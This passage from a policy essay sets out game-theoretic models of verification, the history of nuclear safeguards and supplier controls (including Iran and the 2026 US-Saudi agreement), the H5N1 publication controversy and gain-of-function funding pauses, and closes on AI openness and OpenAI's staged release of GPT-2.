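*Racing to Ruin* (2026) comes closer to that question. It models firms that profit from advancing a technology and share the risk of disaster. If the risk is high compared with the profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. But when firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will give up first. These firms need verification mainly for reassurance, since each would stop if it could see that the others had.

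### Whether the holder should wait

A country or firm that already has the technology faces a different choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models governments that either pause work on superintelligence completely or race on with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Much depends on the "winner's advantage", which runs from 0, where coming first brings no benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A country that pauses alone loses little when this value is near 0, but risks domination by whoever carries on when it is near 1.

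The same issue arises for a holder that is waiting for a safeguard. Suppose a year's delay costs it $b$ in lost benefits, and sharing without the safeguard would do expected harm $H$. There is a chance $g$ that somebody will finish the safeguard within the year, and a chance $q$ that a rival will succeed alone and spread the technology anyway. If the holder is going to share at the end of the year in any case, waiting is worthwhile when

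$g(1-q)H>b$

With $g$ at 0.5, $H$ at 5 and $b$ at 1, the holder should wait if the rival's chance is 20 per cent, because the left side is then 2. At 60 per cent the left side falls to 1 and waiting has no advantage. Long delays are harder to justify, since at 20 per cent a year the chance that no rival has succeeded falls to about half after three years and a third after five. The formula treats the safeguard and the rival as independent, which overstates the case for waiting if the rival is also the party whose cooperation the safeguard needs.

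A holder that cannot take the technology back needs to be more confident that a finished safeguard works. Suppose sharing brings a gain of 1 a year if the safeguard is sound and a loss of 5 a year if it is faulty, and the discount factor is again 0.9. A supplier that can cut off deliveries after one bad year risks losing 5 to gain 10, so it needs to be just over 33 per cent confident. A developer that publishes model weights risks losing 50 to gain the same 10, so it needs to be more than 83 per cent confident. The comparison assumes that harm shows itself within a year and that a cutoff ends it. Canada's experience with CIRUS suggests that a cutoff may not end the harm.

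### Bargains that need less checking

The games above give little reason for optimism about decisive technologies, but they also suggest some remedies. One is to limit how much a side can gain by cheating once. Two sides can split an exchange worth 20 into ten exchanges worth 2 each, and continue only while both deliver. Someone who cheats early then gains 2 and loses all the later exchanges. This deterrent fails at the last exchange, when a cheater has no later exchanges to lose. If both sides know which exchange is last, each expects the other to cheat there, so neither has a reason to behave in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. Leaving the end date open helps prevent this.

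Schelling gave two further reasons for caution about small steps. A large package can offset a clause that favours one side with a clause that favours the other, whereas a single small measure may favour one side too much for both to sign. Disarmament also becomes more delicate as arsenals shrink. Suppose each side feels safe as long as its enemy has fewer than twice as many missiles. If each has 1,000, a cheat must hide another 1,000 to upset the balance, but if each has ten, he needs to hide only ten. The steps closest to zero therefore need the best verification, and in 1946 both governments wanted the number of American bombs reduced to zero.

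Schelling preferred instead that one side make a move and continue only if the other matched it. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had tested no nuclear weapons for some time, although they had no treaty and no right to inspect each other. He thought each held back largely because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. He also thought such an arrangement would last longer if it covered all tests, because two governments are unlikely to settle on the same complicated exceptions without talking. But he called the moratorium tentative and temporary, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

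A party can also pledge something it will lose if it breaks its word. Schelling's examples were rulers in earlier times who exchanged hostages, and he saw the nuclear standoff as a grim version of the same practice. In the game with a prize of 20, a deposit of 15 lowers the required detection probability from 0.89 to 0.5. However, somebody trustworthy has to hold the deposit, and false alarms do more harm. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party 10 per cent of the time, and it forfeits its deposit each time, its average return falls from 3 to 1.3, barely above the 1 it would get if the agreement collapsed.

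The last remedy is to limit only what each side can see for itself. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal and find that most Cold War agreements took this form, with inspections reserved for the rare cases where openness seemed fairly safe. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. Adversaries that had relied on informal understandings then tend to sign lightly monitored deals as a hedge, while those that expect deception take a chance on intensive verification.

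Closed deals suit warships, which are large and look nothing like merchant vessels, but they work poorly for cyber weapons, which are hard to tell from civilian software. Governments could make violations more visible by banning a whole category of technology, including civilian versions. But Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that governments do not want to give up valuable civilian uses to restrain military ones.

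## 1968–2026: nuclear trade under inspection, and its record

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, four years before India's test. India never joined. For countries that did, one rule and one inspectorate replaced the separate promises that buyers such as India had given their suppliers.

Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Article IV recognises a member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as it keeps its promise not to make weapons, and commits members that can help others develop this energy to do so. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

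The American law of 1946 gave other governments no way to qualify for the exchange of information. Under the treaty, a country could qualify by its own conduct, without waiting for its neighbours or for the great powers to disarm.

The drafters also left three gaps. They put no limit on enrichment or reprocessing, so a member may lawfully build most of what it needs for a bomb, provided inspectors can see it. A member may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. A supplier selling to a country outside the treaty had to require inspection of the goods it sold, but not of anything else the buyer owned.

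### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind the treaty requires, first declares all its nuclear material and the design of each plant. Inspectors then audit the declaration. This is fairly easy at a power reactor, because the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. Cameras watch the pond where spent fuel cools, and seals on containers show whether anyone has opened them. As long as these devices work, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge, and its inspectors do not have to remeasure everything at each visit.

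The agency aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The deadlines for detecting a loss, called timeliness goals, are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium.

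Plants that handle material in bulk, as liquid or powder, are much harder. There the inspector works out the material unaccounted for:

$\text{MUF}=\text{opening stock}+\text{receipts}-\text{shipments}-\text{closing stock}$

If no material has been taken, a plant's MUF should be zero, but measurements are never exact. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, about the planned capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho. The IAEA's accuracy standard for such plants is about 1 per cent, so the standard error on a year's accounts is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. If inspectors accept a false alarm one year in twenty, they sound the alarm at a shortfall of 132 kilograms. A theft would have to reach 263 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs, to have a 95 per cent chance of setting it off. A theft of 8 kilograms would set it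 off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing has been taken.

Balancing the accounts every month helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. The standard error falls to less than 7 kilograms, and they would notice the loss of 8 kilograms in one month about a third of the time. Monthly accounts do little to reveal a theft of two-thirds of a kilogram a month for a year. In 2003 Japan disclosed a gap of about 200 kilograms in 25 years of accounts at its older plant at Tokai. Officials blamed poor estimates and plutonium lost in waste, and few outsiders suspected theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out. Inspectors at bulk plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and instruments inside the process. Even with those, a government that wants the fewest doubts about its neighbours should prefer that they have no such plants.

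### Supplier controls after India's test

In 1975 seven supplier governments, including France, which had not joined the treaty, began meeting in London to agree on common export terms. Canada and the United States had learned in 1960 that when one supplier made a concession, other buyers would readily demand it too, and common terms were a way to avoid this. The seven became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines they published in 1978 asked members to require safeguards on listed exports and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but the group has no power to enforce them.

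Suppliers used their leverage. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant in 1976 after American officials threatened its financing for a power reactor, and France stopped work on a similar plant for Pakistan in 1978. Pakistan went ahead by enriching uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had brought home from the Netherlands. The designs belonged to the European enrichment company Urenco, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The two countries responded differently mainly because South Korea depended on the United States for reactors, loans and soldiers.

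Congress went further in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which told the President to negotiate an international fuel authority, backed in the meantime by a stockpile large enough to generate 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity. The assured fuel would go only to states without nuclear weapons that accepted inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants, and placed any they already had under international management. This was a deliberately revocable form of conditional sharing, in which states would receive a steady supply of fuel in return for not learning to make it. The authority never came into being, though the IAEA has kept a modest fuel reserve in Kazakhstan since 2019.

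The Act also rewrote section 123, the part of American law that governs nuclear agreements with other countries. As it now stands in the U.S. Code, the section sets nine conditions. The most important closes one of the treaty's gaps: a buyer without nuclear weapons must keep IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever it came from. Others require American consent before the buyer enriches or reprocesses supplied material, and safeguards that outlast the agreement itself. The United States may also demand its goods back if the buyer explodes a device or ends its safeguards agreement. (How anyone would collect a radioactive reactor from an unwilling owner is another matter.)

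Congress kept a role, but a weaker one than in 1946. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect unless both houses pass a resolution against it. Since 1985, that resolution has needed the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If the President exempts an agreement from a condition, Congress must vote in favour of the agreement before it can take effect.

The new terms affected India at once. The United States had promised in 1963 to fuel a power station at Tarapur, and Indian officials regarded the demand to inspect India's other nuclear facilities as a breach of contract. France took over the fuel supply in 1982. The Suppliers Group did not make inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities a general condition of supply until 1992, eighteen years after the test that prompted the group's founding.

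### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors who visited its declared reactors about twice a year reported no diversion. After the Gulf War of 1991, teams with much wider powers found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly at the nuclear centre inspectors had been visiting. Iraqi engineers had worked on centrifuges and on electromagnetic separation, a method from the American wartime project that other countries had dismissed as obsolete. The consultants of 1946 had worried about processes unknown to inspectors, but nobody was looking for this one even though it was in the published literature.

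After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq's leaders also planned to take the highly enriched fuel from their inspected reactors and make a bomb before the next inspection could expose them, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

The accounting was correct for the material Iraq had declared, but safeguards failed because inspectors were entitled to ask for too little. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes the remedy, a supplementary agreement of 1997 called the Additional Protocol. Under it, inspectors can go to uranium mines and to places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. They can visit at short notice, take environmental samples, and ask for access to undeclared sites to resolve an inconsistency. States must also report research and relevant imports.

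The Protocol is voluntary. According to the Arms Control Association, 144 states have ratified one, which is many for an agreement that opens private workshops to foreign inspectors. But the total overstates the protection, because the states that worry their neighbours most have the best reasons to stay out.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

Inspectors caught North Korea's violation early, but this did not stop the country from building a bomb. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but chemical analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste stores, North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal the day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

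The United States then negotiated a deal to be carried out in stages, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring, and an American-led group promised it two modern power reactors and, until they were ready, half a million tons of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea did not have to satisfy inspectors about its past nuclear activities until much of the first reactor was complete, but it had to do so before the key nuclear parts were delivered. Inspectors confirmed that the freeze held for eight years, but the reactors fell far behind schedule and North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment, which no one was monitoring.

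After American officials confronted North Korea over enrichment in 2002, the fuel shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it withdrew from the treaty. The Security Council did nothing in the crucial months of 2003. China did not want a collapsing neighbour, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The case supports Iklé's warning about detection without consequences. A second reason for caution is that a country can accept peaceful help under the treaty, learn from it, and then leave.

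### The exception for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would sell India civilian nuclear technology. India had tested more bombs in 1998 and was still outside the treaty. It would not put its military plants under inspection, so it could not meet the central condition of the 1978 Act. In December 2006 Congress passed a law that let the President waive that condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which works by consensus, exempted India from the group's own rule on 6 September 2008, after the United States put heavy pressure on the last few doubters. Congress approved the agreement a month later.

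Supporters of the deal argued that some inspection was better than none. India already had the bomb, and withholding reactors for thirty years had not changed that. It had no record of selling weapons technology to others, and it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons, and that the deal gave a country outside the treaty benefits that others had earned by renouncing the bomb.

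The main motives, however, were political. Washington wanted a partner against a rising China, and American companies hoped for contracts. India had not met the condition, but its suppliers waived it because they now valued India more. China soon followed the precedent and supplied more reactors to Pakistan, claiming that an older contract covered them. The Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008, despite the earlier hopes for contracts.

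### Whether civilian help spreads the bomb

All these cases are remembered because something went wrong. Dozens of other countries bought reactors and never tried to build a bomb, so political scientists have compared all states. Their results at first appear to conflict.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000 and compared countries year by year. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, particularly if they also faced military threats, and more likely to acquire a bomb. He argued that civilian help lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme and makes leaders more confident that it would succeed, so they may be tempted to start one in a later crisis.

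Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covered the same half-century but counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, a transfer of weapon-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. France's help with Israel's reprocessing plant is one of the clearest cases.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined whether the IAEA's own aid carries the same risk. The agency's technical cooperation programme covers everything from cancer treatment to uranium processing. Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to be engaged in weapons programmes. This is a problem for the treaty's bargain, because the agency gives this aid partly as a reward for accepting safeguards.

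Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that from 1954 to 2000, countries running or building power reactors were not significantly more likely than others to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepted that a power programme adds technical skill, but argued that it also attracts foreign scrutiny and makes sanctions more painful, because a country with reactors has fuel and investment to lose. South Korea in 1976 fits the pattern he described.

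Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A signed agreement may lead to a reactor, a training course or nothing at all. A power reactor is very different from a reprocessing plant, and starting a weapons programme is much easier than finishing one. Kroenig made a similar point in a 2010 set of replies to Fuhrmann in *International Security*, arguing that the danger was sensitive assistance, not civilian cooperation in general. Other critics in the exchange doubted that the agreements had caused the weapons programmes at all, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian deals.

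That objection concerns selection, and a made-up example shows how much it could matter. Suppose 20 of 100 countries secretly want a bomb. Sixteen of them get civilian help, as do 24 of the other 80. Among the countries that want a bomb, a quarter of those with help and a quarter of those without it start a weapons programme. None of the other countries do. Then 4 of the 40 countries with help start a programme (10 per cent), compared with 1 of the 60 without it (less than 2 per cent). Help appears to raise the risk sixfold, although it has no effect in this example.

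Selection can also hide a real effect. If suppliers refuse most of the countries that want a bomb, most recipients will be countries that do not want one, and nuclear help may look safer than it is. Researchers can control for visible signs of ambition, such as military disputes and rivalry with a nuclear power, but not for intentions that governments have kept secret.

The estimated effects also rest on few cases. By most counts, fewer than two dozen countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so recoding a few of them can change a result. Even a large relative effect can be small in absolute terms. If a typical country had a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a programme in a given year and assistance tripled it, the chance over ten years would rise from about 2 per cent to about 6. A supplier might accept that risk for one buyer but not the combined risk for thirty.

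The studies support strict limits on enrichment and reprocessing technology much better than they support limits on power reactors. It is obvious how enrichment and reprocessing could help a state build weapons, and the findings of Kroenig and of Brown and Kaplow also support limiting them. For reactors under inspection, Miller reports a null result and Fuhrmann a positive one, so the question is unresolved. The data of Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller also stop in 2000, when few states had an Additional Protocol in force, so their results can't show how much the stronger inspections helped.

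### Iran: relief for verified steps

Iran, a treaty member, used Khan's technology to build a secret enrichment plant, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. The agreement Iran signed in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China was the most carefully sequenced bargain in the nuclear record. Iran had to act first, but only by a few months, and it knew what it would get in return. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed the work, and the other side lifted the main nuclear sanctions the same day.

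Further steps would follow over ten years or more. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It applied the Additional Protocol, and inspectors monitored its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. If Iran cheated, any one of the Western signatories could restore the United Nations sanctions, and no country could veto the move. Baruch had sought a similar limit on the veto in 1946, and this time Russia and China agreed to it.

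President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region, but inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran waited a year, then broke the limits one at a time. It stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent that April. The agreement relied on reversible steps, which made it easier to sign but also easier to abandon. Verification had worked and the penalties for Iran were credible, but the agreement had no penalty for the United States, and Iran could respond only by resuming the activity it had given up.

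The IAEA estimated that, before the war of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. This stock contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. By the arithmetic Holdren used for reactor fuel, enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 97 per cent of the separation work needed to make it weapon-grade. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in.

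Iran suspended cooperation under a law its parliament passed later that month. It complained that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors returned for a time, and by November 2025 they had visited many of the facilities that the bombing had missed, according to the IAEA (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

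Inspections in Iran had almost stopped by late 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and that their only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power reactor. They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site, but it cannot check. Its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, states that the agency can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material.

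That is not a finding of diversion. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in October that he saw no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But inspectors have lacked continuity of knowledge for about 18 months, so they would have to find and measure the stock again, and any shortfall might be theft, concealment or uranium buried under rubble.

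On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* said the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China, which had voted against the resolution, hold vetoes. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP, in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), that the move was "an exercise in futility".

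The two sides now disagree about which step should come first, much as Baruch and Gromyko did. The Western governments want inspectors back first and talks without preconditions. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, told Iranian television in November that nobody would enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's demands were met. Coe and Vaynman argue that states fear what inspectors may reveal to an enemy, which helps explain this position. Inspectors surveying what survived the bombing would learn whether Iran could still build a weapon, but their findings would also show the United States and Israel what to bomb next. Iran would have an equally good reason to refuse if it were hiding the uranium, so outsiders can't infer its reason from the refusal alone.

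### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

In July 2026, with the war in Iran unfinished, the United States signed a 30-year nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. The kingdom is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has no power reactors, and has said more than once that it would seek a bomb if Iran got one. Negotiations had stalled for over a decade because the United States demanded that Saudi Arabia adopt the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The United Arab Emirates had accepted a ban on enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, in terms that became known as the "gold standard".

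Instead of the Protocol, the deal relies on a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on the site, and take environmental samples. But the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, found that these powers apply only to sites where the United States and Saudi Arabia work together. They would not cover mines and mills that the Saudis run alone, and would apparently give inspectors no right to visit a suspected secret plant. Inspectors would be well placed to catch diversion from an American-supplied facility, but would struggle to find a secret program like Iraq's.

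Saudi enrichment depends on a two-year joint study, after which both governments would have to agree in writing. The limit would be 5 per cent, or up to 20 after a further study. Raising it would matter a good deal because, by Holdren's method, 71 per cent of the separation work for a bomb is done when uranium reaches 5 per cent enrichment, and about 90 per cent when it reaches 20. The press has reported a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run and that Saudi staff could not enter. In principle, that would make the sharing easier to revoke, though a host government can seize a building, as the consultants of 1946 recognised. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

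The government's case is partly commercial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "multi-billion-dollar partnership" and high standards of non-proliferation, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that the kingdom would otherwise turn to China or Russia. Rubio's argument follows the reasoning of 1953, that a reactor with some inspection is better than a rival's reactor with less. The argument is weaker for enrichment technology, because neither China nor Russia has supplied it to the Saudis, and since 2011 the Suppliers Group's guidelines have made the Additional Protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, a condition for supplying it.

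Not all specialists are hostile to the deal. War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* credits the final text with requiring the study to weigh proliferation risk as well as cost, and to cover conversion, the step that produces the gas for centrifuges. Without a conversion plant, the Saudis would have little to feed a hidden enrichment plant. Grossi has called the inspection terms satisfactory. His opinion carries weight, but his agency depends on the access governments grant it, and it was up to the supplier, which also wanted the sale, to judge whether the terms were enough.

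Congress received the agreement on 24 August, with two classified side letters. In October, Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution to block it. According to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, a close Senate vote was imminent in early December. The deal would take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted against it, and Trump could veto their resolution. He has also insisted that Saudi Arabia first establish relations with Israel, which the agreement does not require. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects them to be able to hinder the agreement even after it takes effect.

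When the United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment in 2009, the United States promised that the Emirates could ask to renegotiate if Washington later offered another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

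## 2011–2024: scientists and AI companies hold back their own results

Universities and companies produce most of the important results in virus research and AI, and no inspectorate like the IAEA oversees either field. So the people who made a discovery have often had to decide for themselves whether to withhold it, while governments have given advice or chosen what to fund.

### The bird flu papers

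In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper about H5N1, a strain of bird flu, to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Each team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies.

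US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, what the journals should do. Its members thought the central finding was important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But they feared that someone could use the full papers to make such a virus. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they voted unanimously that the journals should publish only if the authors removed the details needed to repeat the work.

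The Department of Health and Human Services passed this advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the government was also working on a secure way to share the missing details with people who had a legitimate need for them, such as those who track the virus in birds.

The editors made their cooperation depend on that promise. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), they would consider leaving data out only if the relevant researchers and health workers could get the full results some other way. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, took the same position in public, as California Healthline reported in *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research*. Under this condition, a government delay in building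 a channel for sharing the results would lead to publication, whereas in 1945 the holders of atomic technology had refused to share it until somebody devised a safeguard.

### Why nobody built the channel

When the board met again on 29 March 2012, government officials told its members that, after about three months, they had not yet identified a suitable mechanism.

One obstacle was American export law, which generally exempts research that scientists intend to publish but applies once someone withholds information for security reasons. CTV News reported that if the authors had redacted the papers, the law would have made it impossible to share the missing data. Redaction would therefore have blocked the only way the government planned to share that data.

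Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". An agency that did would have had to decide who in dozens of countries had a legitimate need for the details, and then stop those people from passing them on. The number of people who needed the details to protect public health might have been too large to keep them secret.

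Meanwhile, opinion abroad had turned against redaction. After a World Health Organization meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers. Its members questioned the authors, saw unpublished data and heard a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision.

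The majority concluded that the papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They thought the data might help health workers recognise dangerous strains, and worried that American redaction would damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus. They also doubted the health benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

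The board's majority probably changed its mind both because of the new evidence and because the channel did not exist. Berns stressed the missing channel, and CTV News reported a member as saying that the board would have preferred to stick with redaction. But the dissenters voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, for which there was no channel either, so the content of the papers must have mattered at least to them.

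The health secretary and Francis Collins, the NIH director, accepted the board's advice in April, according to *The Scientist*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he obtained an export licence from the Dutch government.

That November the board drafted the general test it had lacked a year earlier. It listed four signs that a finding might need restricted circulation: the work produces a more dangerous virus, the harm could come soon, countermeasures such as vaccines are inadequate, and misuse would take little further knowledge or skill. The board suggested that authors might delay a finding until others had developed or tested countermeasures and made them widely available. This is a better condition than "effective enforceable safeguards", since outsiders can check whether a vaccine exists and how many doses are in stock. But the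 board did not say how much vaccine would be enough. It also said that a finding might need restricting even if it showed only some of the four signs, and that a single sign might be decisive, which left much to the judgement of whoever applied the test.

### Pauses in the research

In January 2012, while the board deliberated, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time for public discussion and did not say what would have to happen before they resumed. They later extended the pause and ended it after a year, in effect deciding for themselves that the conditions for resuming had been met. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, quotes three of the leading researchers as saying that these conditions "have been met in some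 countries".

The next pause followed a series of accidents. In 2014 American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The accidents cast doubt on claims that careful laboratories could safely handle newly created pathogens, although none of them involved one. One group of scientists called for a halt until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that nobody could accurately predict its benefits.

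On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. Agency heads could exempt urgently necessary work. The pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy. Outsiders could see whether this condition had been met, but officials could meet it by adopting a policy whether or not that policy made laboratories safer.

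The process took more than three years and included two symposia, a contractor's study of risks and benefits, and another report by the board. In December 2017 the health department adopted a new framework and ended the pause for its own research. A panel above the funding agency would review proposals for research that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. One criterion was whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers this the most important criterion, because studying a disease that would never otherwise arise brings great risk and little protection.

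The department reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet when other researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, or most of the work may have been escaping review. Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

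A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They released the new version almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

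*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work likely to make a biological agent more dangerous, with serious consequences for society. A single independent body must review any proposal that might turn into such work. Researchers declare in writing whether their projects are covered, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. After a false declaration, a researcher or institution can lose federal funding for up to five years. These audits and penalties are closer to inspection and enforcement than anything in the earlier policies.

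The ban still covers only work that the government pays for, and officials acknowledge that extending it to private research would take a new law. It does not prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign organisation on the government's list of concern is involved. Journals still largely decide what to publish. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours tighter control, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the agencies might apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

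In 2011 American officials tried to control the results of a finished experiment. By 2026 they were mainly trying to prevent such experiments by withholding funding. This approach avoids the problem of the secret channel, but it is not conditional sharing, because no safeguard would make the banned research eligible for funding again.

### Openness in AI and the release of GPT-2

In the 2010s AI researchers routinely published most of their methods, and often their code. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expected this openness to do mostly good in the near term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He worried about the final stages of developing very powerful AI. If every developer knew what the leader knew, the leader would have no margin in which to slow down and make its system safe. But he also thought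 openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the technology.

Bostrom therefore distinguished sharing safety techniques, which seemed beneficial in nearly every case, from sharing code or scientific advances, which could make a race between developers closer.

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At first OpenAI published only a version with 124 million parameters. It then released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

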